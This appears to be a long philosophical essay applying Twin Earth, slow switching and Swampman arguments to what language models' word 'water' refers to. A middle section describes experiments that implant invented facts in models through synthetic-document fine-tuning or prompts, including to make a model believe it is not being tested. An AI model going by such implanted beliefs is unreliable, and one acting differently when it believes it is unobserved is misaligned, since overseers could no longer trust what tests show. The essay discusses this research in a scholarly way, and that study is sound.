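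Even "jade" may not be a successful example. Oved and colleagues ask whether it means "jadeite or nephrite", or has no meaning because its users wrongly assume that it picks out a single kind of mineral. If it has no meaning, then "water" might refer to nothing when used by a model that learned the word equally from both planets, even though each writer's "water" referred to something.

### Partial denotation

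In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field proposed another way to describe a word with two candidate referents. His example was "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass, which is the same at every speed, from its relativistic mass, which is its proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. Newtonian physicists held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true of proper mass. At everyday speeds the two quantities are almost equal, and nothing the Newtonians did singled out one of them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field thought that there was no fact about which one they referred to, and that "mass" partially referred to both.

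Such a word can still appear in true sentences. A sentence is true if it is true for every candidate, false if it is false for every candidate, and otherwise neither. The table shows the results of this rule for the mixed model, alongside the two previous answers, when no prompt indicates a planet.

| Sentence | "Water" refers to H2O | "Water" covers both liquids | "Water" partially refers to each |
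|---|---|---|---|
| Water is wet. | True | True | True |
| Water is H2O. | True | False | Neither |
| All water is H2O or XYZ. | True | True | True |
| There is water on both planets. | False | True | False |

The last row shows how partial reference differs from reference to a broad kind. With partial reference, the sentence is false whichever liquid we choose, because only one planet has that liquid, but it is true if the word refers to a broad kind that includes both liquids.

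Partial reference suits the mixed model because it doesn't require anyone to have treated the two liquids as one kind, and it doesn't make every truth learned from Twin Earth false. Most of what the model writes about water would be true whichever liquid the word referred to. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* describes a similar case in mathematics. Minus one has two square roots, and there seems to be no fact about which of them a foreign mathematician's symbol refers to, yet the mathematician's typical statements are true either way. For the mixed model, the sentences that are neither true nor false are those that a well-informed writer on one planet would accept and a well-informed writer on the other would reject. Because writers on the two planets differ over these sentences, training on them also pushes the model to distinguish the planets.

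The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are probabilities about who wrote a passage, not measures of how far the word refers to each liquid. Field's rule doesn't use them, so it would give the same results for an even mixture. This is a weakness when the shares are very unequal, because a single Twin Earth sentence in a vast corpus should not stop "Water is H2O" from being true. Someone who favors partial reference therefore needs a minimum share for a source to count, and that threshold will be as vague as the one the dominance view needs.

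Mandelkern and Linzen accept a reviewer's suggestion that language models belong to many speech communities because their training data is so diverse. They say this could make it highly indeterminate what models' words refer to, and that the same plausibly applies to people on a smaller scale. Someone who grew up at a spaceport, hearing travelers from both planets say "water", would be in the mixed model's position, except that they could ask a traveler which liquid was in a glass.

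### One word or two?

English has two words spelled "bat", one for the animal and one for the club, and nobody asks which of these "bat" refers to in general. If the two planets' words "water" are related in the same way, the mixed model has learned two words that share a token, and the question of what its word "water" refers to is badly put. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), Putnam says he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", sometimes with a footnote about XYZ, and that whether he treated it as the same word would depend on why he was translating.

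Miller (2025), in *'Water' and 'Water'*, thinks that the question matters more than this, and that Putnam's argument depends on it. Miller looks for something that could make Oscar1's "water" and Oscar2's "water" the same word, and rejects each candidate:

- Sameness of meaning can't do it, because Putnam's conclusion is that the meanings differ.
- Sameness of sound can't do it either. A man with a cold pronounces "water" differently but doesn't use a different word.
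- Some philosophers trace each word to the event in which it originated. The word on Earth and the word on Twin Earth have separate origins, and two exactly similar events are still two events.
- David Kaplan treats a word as something that lasts through time, with individual utterances as its stages. Two stages belong to one word only if they descend from a common ancestor, and the two planets' utterances have none.

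Miller concludes that Putnam faces a dilemma. If the Oscars use the same word, Putnam must explain what makes it the same. If they use different words, they know different words. Knowing a word is part of someone's psychology, so the Oscars would then be in different psychological states, and one premise of Putnam's argument would be false. Miller claims only that Twin Earth supports externalism less well than people think, not that externalism is false.

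A defender of Putnam can say that knowing one word rather than its duplicate is a relation to something outside the speaker, so it isn't part of his narrow psychological state. Miller finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what the word is. The reply seems good enough to me, since Putnam only needs the two men to be alike in some way that doesn't determine what they refer to. That likeness is easy to specify for the twin models, because their weights are the same numbers whether we count one word or two.

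The mixed model has one word "water" in Mandelkern and Linzen's sense of "word", a string of symbols that may or may not have a meaning, and that string has one number in the model's vocabulary. If we count words by origin, its corpus contains two. But counting them this way doesn't tell us which one the model has produced when it writes "Water is wet" with no cue. Training added together adjustments from both planets' passages, and each adjustment depended on the weights that earlier ones had left, so the output doesn't come from either planet's text alone. You can usually tell from the rest of the sentence which word "bat" is, but often not with "water". Anyone who says the model has two words must therefore say either that it is indeterminate which one it has produced or that the prompt determines it.

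### Reference that follows the prompt

Putnam allowed the reference of natural-kind words to vary somewhat with context. Their usual sense depends on a substance's underlying structure, but people's interests determine which properties are important. Someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it "water", and whether tiger-like, silicon-based animals on Mars count as tigers depends on the context. Koch similarly suggests that a chat can determine what a name refers to. If a user on Twin Earth asks the mixed model how to purify the water in a well, it is natural to take the answer to be about XYZ.

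There are two ways to develop this idea. In the first, "water" refers to the liquid of whichever planet has the greater weight given the model's evidence. With one cue, Twin Earth has a weight of 0.69, so the word would refer to XYZ. This is hard to believe, because a slight change in the prompt could move the weight from 0.51 to 0.49 and change the reference while changing nothing else important. It also fits badly with externalism, since Oscar1's word referred to H2O because of what was in his lakes, regardless of how strong his evidence was.

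The second relies on the user. When a person on Twin Earth types "water", that use of the word has its own history leading back to XYZ. The model picks up the word from the user, much as Luke picked up "Peano" from a text. This fits externalism better, and the reference no longer depends on small changes in a probability. But it requires the model to take the word's reference from the conversation even though it learned the word in pretraining, and someone who thinks pretraining settles the reference will reject that.

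The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a novelist on Earth, writing about an imaginary planet, asks the mixed model to continue a scene in a chemistry class, and the scene happens to include several words that are common on Twin Earth and rare on Earth. The model gives Twin Earth a weight of 0.98 and writes that water is XYZ. According to the first version, the sentence is about XYZ and is true. According to the second, it is about whatever the novelist's word "water" refers to, which is H2O unless the story gives the word a new meaning. If the prompt is instead just the word "Water", sent by a program with no connection to a person or planet, the second version can't determine what the word refers to. Here partial reference seems the best answer, at least for a model trained on as much Twin Earth text as this one.

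## A model moved from one planet's text to the other's

Developers could also train a model on Earth text first and Twin Earth text afterwards, rather than on both at once. Its word "water" would start out referring to H2O, if it referred to anything, and might come to refer to XYZ. Philosophers have debated a similar change in people since 1988, when Tyler Burge imagined someone who moves between the two planets without knowing it.

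### The traveler who does not notice

Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, describes a version with a single move. A man falls asleep on Earth, and someone takes him to Twin Earth during the night. He wakes up in a place that looks exactly like home. When he first points at some XYZ and says "That's water", he is wrong, because his word still refers to H2O. After several years of living with XYZ and talking to people who use "water" for it, he says "That's water" about some XYZ and is right. Philosophers call this slow switching.

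In Burge's original version, quoted in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002), the person moves back and forth many times and stays long enough on each planet to acquire the local concepts. After decades of this, the traveler is told about the moves but still can't work out, by comparing memories, which periods were on which planet.

Something similar can happen on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives the example of "chicory" and "endive", which name similar salad greens but swap meanings between American and British English. An American who can't tell the greens apart could move to Britain and, after some years, mean a different plant by "endive" without noticing.

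It is hard to say when a switch is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes the view of the philosopher Jane Heal, who points out that in the first few days a traveler would explain "water" with a mixture of samples, such as last week's bath on Earth and today's glass on Twin Earth. Heal builds on Putnam's idea that water is whatever is the same liquid as certain samples. On her view, the switch happens when samples the traveler remembers from the new planet replace the old ones as the standard.

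### Replacement or addition

On one reading of the story, the traveler's new concept replaces the old one; on the other, he has both concepts and a single word for them. Gibbons prefers the second reading, because contact with a new liquid can easily give someone a concept, but it isn't obvious how it could take one away. If the man remembers swimming in the salty ocean as a child, he seems to be thinking about H2O, wherever he is now. Burge agreed, and Kraay quotes his 1998 remark that "displacement was never part of the switching cases", at least as he understood them.

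If the traveler has both concepts, something has to determine which one he is using. Gibbons compares him to a woman who has two cousins named Vinnie, one on each side of the family, and thinks they are one person. She remembers one Vinnie dancing at a wedding and tells her mother's relatives, "Vinnie sure can dance". Later she remembers the other Vinnie dancing at her uncle's party and says the same thing to her father's relatives. She uses the name in the same way both times, but she refers to a different man each time because each memory comes from a different man. Gibbons accepts that many of her thoughts will have no such clear source and may not be determinately about either cousin.

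Some sentences are awkward however we interpret them. Suppose the traveler says he now drinks only water, but years ago he drank water with gin in it. He seems to be comparing two ways of drinking one liquid. We could start from his present glass and conclude that both uses of "water" refer to XYZ, or start from his memory and conclude that both refer to H2O. Heal thinks either interpretation could be appropriate, depending on our purposes.

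### The memory argument

Burge used slow switching to argue that people know what they are thinking even if externalism is true. Someone who judges "I am thinking that water is wet" thinks that water is wet in making that judgment. Whatever "water" refers to in the thought, it refers to the same thing in the judgment, so the judgment can't be wrong.

In 1989 Paul Boghossian replied with an argument about memory. Suppose Oscar1 thinks, while on Earth, that water is wet, and a slow switch then replaces his concept of water.

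1. If Oscar1 forgets nothing, he still knows later whatever he knew earlier.
2. He forgets nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know what he was thinking before it.
4. So he did not know it at the time either.

The third premise seems plausible because Oscar1 can no longer form the old thought. If someone tells him that he has moved but not when, he also can't say whether he was thinking about H2O or XYZ last year.

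Critics have rejected each of the premises. Gibbons argues against the first by pointing out that a person can't know something without the concepts needed to think it, so someone who loses a concept can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Anthony Brueckner rejected the second premise and counted losing the concept as forgetting. Burge and Gibbons reject the third. They hold that memory normally keeps the content of the original thought, so Oscar1 still knows that he was thinking that water is wet.

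Peter Ludlow proposed that a memory instead takes its content from the place where the person recalls it. A traveler who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will recall on Twin Earth that people can drown in XYZ, which is useful to know. But his memory of once thinking that water was delicious would become false, because he was not thinking about XYZ at the time. In *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, de Sá Pereira (2016) still defends this view of memory, though Ludlow later changed it. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson complains that both sides have ignored what scientists know about memory.

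Kraay concludes that the addition view is the better defense, because the replacement view prevents the traveler from remembering any earlier thought about water. Even on the addition view, the traveler can't tell whether the liquid he used to think about is the one now in his glass. Most externalists accept this, saying that knowing what you think doesn't require being able to distinguish it from every thought that would seem the same.

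### Running the Earth model on Twin Earth

Suppose a company on Twin Earth copies the Earth model onto its own computers and lets the public use it. The model's weights never change. Users ask about the XYZ in their gardens and kettles, and the model gives the answers it would give on Earth.

The model stays in the position of the traveler on his first morning on Twin Earth. The traveler changes because he remembers what he has drunk and heard, and on Heal's account, reference shifts when remembered samples become the new standard. The model remembers no samples, since it starts every chat with the same weights, however long it has been running. If it tells a gardener "Your roses need water", the sentence is strictly false, because the roses need XYZ, but the gardener will still give them XYZ.

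At this stage, only something about the people around the model can change what its words refer to. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting a speaker's words by the speaker's current environment unless there is a reason not to, such as the speaker having just arrived. It is unclear whether this exception covers a model that has been on the planet for ten years but has learned nothing there.

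The company may also have tried several models and selected this one because its advice about XYZ was good. Someone who thinks that states get their content from what they were selected for could say that the model's states now represent XYZ. But the company's choice explains only why this model is running on Twin Earth, since training on text about H2O produced its weights.

### Twin Earth text in the prompt

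A service could save notes from earlier chats and put them in later prompts, which would give the model something like a traveler's memories. Users could also paste in Twin Earth newspapers or a chemistry textbook. Either would change the model's activations but not its weights.

No prompt could change what "water" refers to if the share of text decided it, because even a million-token prompt is only one fifteen-millionth the size of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. If current use decided it instead, a single line from a user on Twin Earth might be enough, as it might be for the mixed model. The change would be immediate and would end with the chat, so it would not be a slow switch. Similarly, a traveler who learns on the first morning that the locals use "water" for a different liquid can decide to use the word their way right away.

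It matters, then, whether the model adopts claims in the prompt or only reports them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested this with false statements. They placed a statement between special tags in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions whose answers depended on it. When the original model's answers relied on the statement, they almost always attributed it to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of other false statements, putting the relevant statement in the tags before each document. On simple questions about statements that were not in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model used the statement without mentioning its source 86% of the time, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

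The original model thus behaved like a traveler who reports what the locals say. If it wrote "according to the text, water is XYZ", we could take this to mean either that the locals have a false theory about H2O or that they use "water" for something else. The fine-tuned model would be more likely to write "water is XYZ" without attributing the claim to the text. That makes it a better candidate for having adopted the local word, but it would do the same if a user on Earth had made the statement up.

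### Fine-tuning on Twin Earth text

Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent of the traveler's years on the new planet, because it leaves a lasting change in the weights.

A toy model with one weight shows why it is hard to say when the reference would change. Let w₀ be the weight after training on Earth text and a the value that fits Twin Earth text best. Suppose that each update moves the weight a fraction η of the remaining distance to a. After n updates,

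wₙ = (1 − η)ⁿ w₀ + [1 − (1 − η)ⁿ] a.

The first term is what remains of the Earth text's influence, and the second is the influence of the Twin Earth text. The two have equal weight after about 693 updates if η is 0.001, but after only about 347 if the developers double η. So the number of updates can't decide the reference unless the reference also depends on a setting that developers choose for convenience.

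The share of text is no better as a measure. The Twin Earth text could supply half of the weight's value while making up a tiny part of everything the model has read. Real fine-tuning can have large effects with very little text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents to change a large model's answers about a subject. At 500 tokens each, those documents would total 20 million tokens, or about one part in 750,000 of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The weights of a real network affect one another, so nobody can divide them neatly into an Earth part and a Twin Earth part. Even so, an account of reference based on influence will give a different date for the switch from one based on token counts.

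An advocate of current use could say that "water" changes its reference at the very first update. From then on, the training program measures the model's errors against what people on Twin Earth wrote, and Koch's idea that developers build a model to use words as they are used in its training text would now support XYZ as the referent. But people on Twin Earth also start correcting the traveler on the first day, and nobody thinks one correction completes the traveler's switch. More plausibly, the standard changes at once and the model's habits follow gradually, and in the meantime "water" partially refers to each liquid.

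The choice between replacement and addition also arises for the model. If it recites an Earth poem about the sea after fine-tuning, Gibbons's account suggests that "water" in the poem still refers to H2O, because the line comes from an Earth writer. If it answers a chemistry question with something it learned only from Twin Earth textbooks, the word refers to XYZ. Most of its sentences about water are harder to assign to one liquid or the other. "Water is wet" comes from weights that both planets' texts have shaped, and the model has no separate memory of a wedding or a party to determine which liquid the word refers to.

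### When the new text matches the old

The change could also happen without any sign of it in the text. Suppose all the text dates from before the 1780s and writers on the two planets produced the same words. Developers train two models on the same Earth text. They then fine-tune the first on more Earth text and the second on the Twin Earth counterpart of that text, so the two models have the same weights after every update. If the second model's word "water" comes to refer to XYZ, it does so while its weights are identical to those of the first model, whose word still refers to H2O.

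Suppose that the Twin Earth text also repeats what the model has learned from Earth. In the toy example, a equals w₀, so the formula gives wₙ = w₀ for every n. The weight stays the same even as the Twin Earth text's share of the sum rises from zero toward one. In practice, individual batches would change the weights slightly, but in the ideal case the file is the same before and after fine-tuning, as it was for the company that only ran the Earth model.

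An externalist who thinks that this fine-tuning changes the reference, but that running the model doesn't, can point out that fine-tuning would have changed the weights if people on Twin Earth had written something else, whereas running the model never changes them. After fine-tuning, the weights are as they are partly because text about XYZ left them unchanged, which is a real causal connection to XYZ. But it is a strange way to acquire a new content, since the weights are the same as before and the connection consists only in the fact that different text would have changed them.

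This case makes Boghossian's second premise unusually clear. With a human traveler, Brueckner could say that losing the concept is a kind of forgetting. But the model's weights are the same as before, so anyone who says it has forgotten something must accept that forgetting requires no internal change. Whether a model knows what it means at all is a separate question. Suppose a user tells it about the fine-tuning and it writes, "I used 'water' for water before, too." On the replacement view this is false, because the second "water" now refers to XYZ. On the addition view it could be true, but the user could not learn from it which liquid the word referred to before.

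### A false belief about H2O or a true one about XYZ

Fine-tuning on modern Twin Earth text changes the Earth model's output from "water is H2O" to "water is XYZ". The model may have acquired a false belief about H2O, or its word "water" may now refer to XYZ, in which case the new sentence is true.

*The Importance of Concepts* (Sawyer, 2018) distinguishes a change of subject from a change of theory, which helps to separate the two descriptions. "Meat" once meant food in general and now means animal flesh, so people who use the word today are talking about something different. On Sawyer's account, "whale" also changed its meaning when people stopped defining whales as fish and began to define them as mammals, but they were still talking about whales and had changed their theory of them. Sawyer argues that the subject stayed the same because the word kept expressing the same concept, even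 though its meaning in the language changed. The fine-tuned model has a new and false theory of the old liquid if its "water" is like "whale", and a new subject if it is like "meat".

Where a model's training documents came from can affect what its beliefs are about and whether they are true. Suppose a chemistry teacher on Twin Earth writes an accurate lesson on XYZ, and someone on Earth invents exactly the same lesson to see whether a model will believe it. The inventor's word "water" refers to H2O, so what the invented lesson says about water is false. A model fine-tuned on the invented lesson has had no contact with XYZ, so it is natural to say it has a false belief about H2O. A model fine-tuned on enough lessons from Twin Earth might instead have a true belief about XYZ, even if the lessons match word for word and the two models are therefore identical.

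### Experiments with invented facts

Researchers have done the Earth half of this experiment many times. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat an invented fact as true, and developers fine-tune a second model on them. One purpose is to make a model believe it is not being tested, so researchers can see how it behaves. Slocum and colleagues asked how deeply models believe such facts. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, and gave it one invented fact at a time, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed the 40,000 documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations.

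They tested whether the model used the fact where it was only indirectly relevant, such as when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the fact, either by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probes to the invented statements.

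Fine-tuned models generally used the facts and defended them. Models that had only read the facts in a prompt also used them, but often gave them up when challenged. The standard probes classified most of the facts as true in both cases. The main exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity instead of the inverse-square law. A model fine-tuned on the inverse-cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

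For a model trained on modern Earth text, "water is XYZ" is like a false law of gravity, because it contradicts a fact that comes up throughout chemistry. The model would probably use XYZ in some answers and revert to H2O in others. A model trained only on text from before the 1780s would have learned no formula for water that XYZ would need to replace. The closest case in the experiments is invented events dated after the model's training text ends. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter kind of probe, on a smaller model, to separate invented facts from genuine knowledge. It detected most of the invented facts, but missed all of those about these later events and three of the five sets about plausible earlier events.

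None of these tests could show whether the fine-tuned model's word "water" refers to H2O or XYZ. They measure how far the model relies on a sentence and how closely its activations resemble those for sentences it treats as true. A sentence could pass whether it was a firmly held falsehood about H2O or a well-learned truth about XYZ. Since identical documents could come from either planet, the model's answers and activations could all be the same whichever substance the word refers to.

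A failed test would be no easier to interpret. A model that returned to "water is H2O" under pressure might have kept its old concept or only the old sentence. If a probe could tell the new sentence from older knowledge, the cause might be the style of the documents. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if it does. They also decoded words from the activations and found far fewer like "false" and "wrong" in their fine-tuned model than in the original. This is evidence that the fine-tuned model did not internally represent the statement as false, but it does not show what the statement was about.

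### Saved copies

Developers can save a model's weights before fine-tuning and at intervals during it, then give every copy the same prompts, whereas Burge's traveler can't go back and question an earlier self. Developers could find the update after which the model first gave "XYZ" a higher probability than "H2O", and see how its vectors for "water" had changed by then. This would date the change in what the model writes, but dating the change in reference would first require a theory linking the two.

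The developers may also have a log of which batches came from which planet, which the traveler lacks. Suppose they put the oldest and newest copies in one chat. The old copy writes "water is H2O" and the new one writes "water is XYZ". If the reference has changed, both are right, because they are using "water" for different substances. If it hasn't, the new copy is wrong and the old one can rightly correct it. The transcript would be the same either way. When the two planets' texts match and fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged, the copies would not even appear to disagree, and only the log would record that the model had moved.

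## Identical weights that no training produced

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, turns some of its matter into an exact copy of a person. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks and talks like anyone else. It may ask for a glass of water, although it has never seen or tasted water and nobody has taught it the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by its words and has no thoughts.

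Externalists explain the difference between Oscar1 and Oscar2 by their different pasts, but Swampman has no past. Similarly, the twin models learned their weights from writers on two planets, but a random number generator could, in principle, happen to produce the same weights without any text.

### Swampman and selection history

Swampman is a problem above all for theories that base meaning on selection history, which philosophers call teleosemantic theories. Ruth Millikan published an influential one in 1984. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Internal states can have functions too. When a fly passes a frog, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells did this reliably ate better and had more offspring, so the cells' function is to signal flies. If they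 fire at a pellet, they fail at that function, and the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

Purely causal theories have trouble explaining such mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give an example based on an argument by Jerry Fodor. Dogs usually cause a certain state in someone's brain, but in poor light a horse can cause it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent both dogs and badly lit horses, and it could never be wrong. A selection theory allows the state to represent only dogs, because evolution or learning kept it for its response to dogs. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), these theories also require the rest of the system to use the state in the right way, as the frog's tongue does.

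Swampman's brain works just like a person's, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it. Millikan's theory therefore implies that Swampman has no thoughts about water, and that even its heart does not have the function of pumping blood. Millikan accepts this, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that something able to hold a conversation about the weather has no thoughts about water.

Evolution is also too slow to explain much of what ordinary people think about. *Making AI Intelligible* points out that people care about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. Nicholas Shea's theory deals with both problems by allowing learning to give states their content, as evolution can. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. Once it starts to act and get feedback, the states that become established because they lead to success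 acquire content. If Swampman reaches for a glass of water whenever it is thirsty, and this keeps working, it can come to have thoughts about water even though it has no ancestors.

### A weight file made by chance

A 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a language model in Swampman's position. Developers train one model in the usual way, then give a second model random starting weights. By an extraordinary coincidence, these weights all match the trained model's.

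Suppose that the model has 7 billion weights and that each takes up 16 bits, so the file has 112 billion bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of equally likely files is

2^(112 billion) ≈ 10^(33.7 billion).

The odds of matching a given file are thus about 1 in 10 to the power 34 billion. Accepting an approximate match would not help much. Developers often compress weights to four bits each with little loss of performance, but the odds of matching just four bits per weight are still about 1 in 10 to the power 8.4 billion. Swampman is also extremely improbable, and philosophers don't usually count this against the thought experiment, since a theory of what content is should apply to any possible case.

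Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the chance-made model's states are not about anything. Nothing in the world affected them and no process selected them, so there is no objective basis for calling some of the model's outputs correct and others incorrect. If a user asks what to give a thirsty guest, both models write "water", and the user can act on either output. On this view, only the trained model has answered correctly. The chance-made model has produced text that the user can read as a correct answer.

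The weights produce only numbers, and a program needs a list that pairs each number with a token to turn them into text. Swampman's case has no equivalent of this list. If people on Earth made the list from English text, the string "water" on the screen has a history that leads back to H2O, even though the weights have no such history. With a list made on Twin Earth, the same weights would produce the Twin Earth word. This is a little like fridge magnets with a word printed on each. If they fall on the floor and happen to spell "water is wet", one magnet may well bear the English word "water", because a manufacturer printed it there, but nobody has said that water is wet. The ants' tracks in the sand lack even this much history.

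### Training as selection

The trained model has a stronger claim to meaning than the chance-made one only if training can connect its states to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a text-trained model can be about anything outside text, regardless of how people interpret them, and call this the vector grounding problem. On their account, a vector is about something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

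They think models can easily meet the requirement about information. Text carries traces of the world because its writers live in it. People rely on the same kind of indirect connection to think about things like enriched uranium, which most of them have never been near.

Selection is harder to establish, because the immediate aim of pretraining is to predict tokens, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns fine-tuning, in which raters rank a model's answers partly for factual accuracy. Suppose a vector helps the model say correctly that ice floats on water. Fine-tuning favors whatever produces better answers, so the vector survives partly because it carries information about water. It then has the function of carrying that information, and the model misrepresents water if the vector leads to a false answer. Vectors can have such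 functions even in a model that often makes mistakes.

More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can do the same in limited domains. Writers can describe one situation in more ways than a network can memorize, so the network predicts more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation and works out from that what a writer might put next.

Their clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that researchers could use probes to determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new position. Yuan and Søgaard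 (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board from the moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat training in general as a form of selection. Evolution keeps traits that help an organism survive and reproduce, and training keeps weights that lower the loss. Mutations are random, whereas a training program moves the weights in a direction it has calculated will lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant to selection theories, because in both cases there is a goal that can be pursued normally or abnormally.

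Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's ideas to words instead of internal states. Grindrod doubts that a language model is a source of mental content, but argues that its outputs can be meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists. Millikan held that words have their own functions. People keep using "water" as they do because this often enough helps both speakers and hearers. The word has survived on Earth because it helped people deal with H2O, and on Twin Earth because it helped them deal with XYZ. If training leads each twin model to reproduce its planet's word, that word could keep its function even if nothing inside the model represents a liquid.

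### Selected for what?

One worry about pretraining is that it rewards agreement with writers rather than with the facts. Before the 1780s most writers took water to be an element, so a model trained on their text would have a lower loss if it also treated water as one. A skeptic can say that the function of the model's vectors is to track what people write about water rather than water itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. This is a good reply as long as the writers are mostly right. It works especially well for Othello because a list of moves can't be wrong about the position the way a chemistry book can be wrong about water. Text about water falls in between, since writers are rarely wrong about whether it is wet.

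Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, extends the worry to fine-tuning. (The article is in a journal issue dated 2023 but appeared in May 2026, and it responds to the 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument.) Cojocariu agrees that training involves selection but asks what it selects for. A frog's fly detector has to work in the world or the frog goes hungry, whereas a model only has to produce text that people approve of. The raters know the world from experience, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text, so Cojocariu says that it borrows its connection to the world from them. The frog's cells also respond to a fly while it is there and stop when it leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's vector for "fire", but the vector doesn't respond to fires in this way.

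These differences are real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries sets it apart from animals. It is less clear that they prevent reference. Someone who knows about uranium only from books can't detect it either, and their connection to it also comes through other people. Cojocariu could answer that this person has plenty of direct contact with other things, which a text-trained model lacks.

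Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of the word "outside" changes quickly because going outside is now deadly, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that a model tracks text about a world, not the world itself. An externalist can accept the example and draw a different conclusion. A self-help book from Earth would give the same bad advice on Mars, and its words would still refer to things on Earth. If a model's words don't adapt to Mars, that is some reason to think they are still about Earth, like the words of the Earth model that a company runs on Twin Earth.

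The raters' mistakes are a bigger difficulty. If the raters all share a false belief about water, fine-tuning will reward the model for repeating it. It is then unclear why the vector's function should be to carry information about water and not about the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that developers tell raters to reward accuracy, so a rater can be wrong. The difficulty is smaller for models that control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines language and images with records of a robot's movements. If some of a model's states survive training because they help a robot fill a glass, their success depends on whether liquid ends up in the glass.

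Even then, selection might not settle which liquid the twin models' vectors represent. Selection theorists disagree about similar cases in animals. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the states a toad uses to catch flies represent small, dark, moving objects. By analogy, a model's vector for "water" might represent a clear, drinkable liquid, with the same content in both twins. Or it might represent the substance actually involved in the successes, which was H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Raters on the two planets would give the same scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer either answer. A selection theory can make content depend on a thinker's past without implying Putnam's conclusion about water.

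### Text that nobody wrote

The weight file produced by chance lacks both training and a connection to people who had encountered water. To see which of these matters, suppose training takes place but nobody wrote the text. A random generator produces a corpus that matches the Earth corpus letter for letter, and developers train a model on it in the usual way, ending up with the same weights as the Earth model.

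A program is even less likely to produce the training corpus at random than to produce the weights directly. If it picks 15 trillion tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the odds of matching a given corpus are 1 in 10 to the power 75 trillion. There are far more possible corpora of that length than possible files of 7 billion weights. So if developers always use the same training procedure and starting weights, some different corpora must produce exactly the same file, but nobody could hope to find two sensible ones that do.

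An ordinary copy of a trained file also gets its weights without being trained itself, but not by chance. If training had given the original a different weight, the copy would have that weight too. The table compares what different theories imply about "water" in four files with identical weights. It is based on the assumptions that training on human text can give a model's words or states content, and that selection theorists take the content of "water" to be H2O rather than the more general content.

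| How the file came about | Word history | Selection history | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Earth text | H2O | H2O | The shared structural content |
| Ordinary copy of that file | H2O | H2O | The shared structural content |
| Training on chance text | Nothing | Functions to do with text, but not with water | The shared structural content |
| Chance weights | Nothing, unless the token list supplies a history | Nothing | The shared structural content |

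Word history gives the same result for both chance cases because neither file is connected to anyone who used the word "water", apart from the token list. Koch holds that a model's words borrow their reference from the training text, and chance text has no reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misunderstands how a language model uses internet posts as data. The example gives this objection some support, since the training program performs the same calculations whether or not anyone meant anything by the text. Koch could reply that a photocopier also works the same way on a letter and on a random pattern of ink, but only the copy of the letter has a message.

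On selection theories, training matters even when the text is random. The vectors in the model trained on chance text survived because they lowered the loss, so they may have the function of helping to predict that text. But they carry no information about water, because water had no influence on the text. The model therefore meets part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection requirement but not their information requirement.

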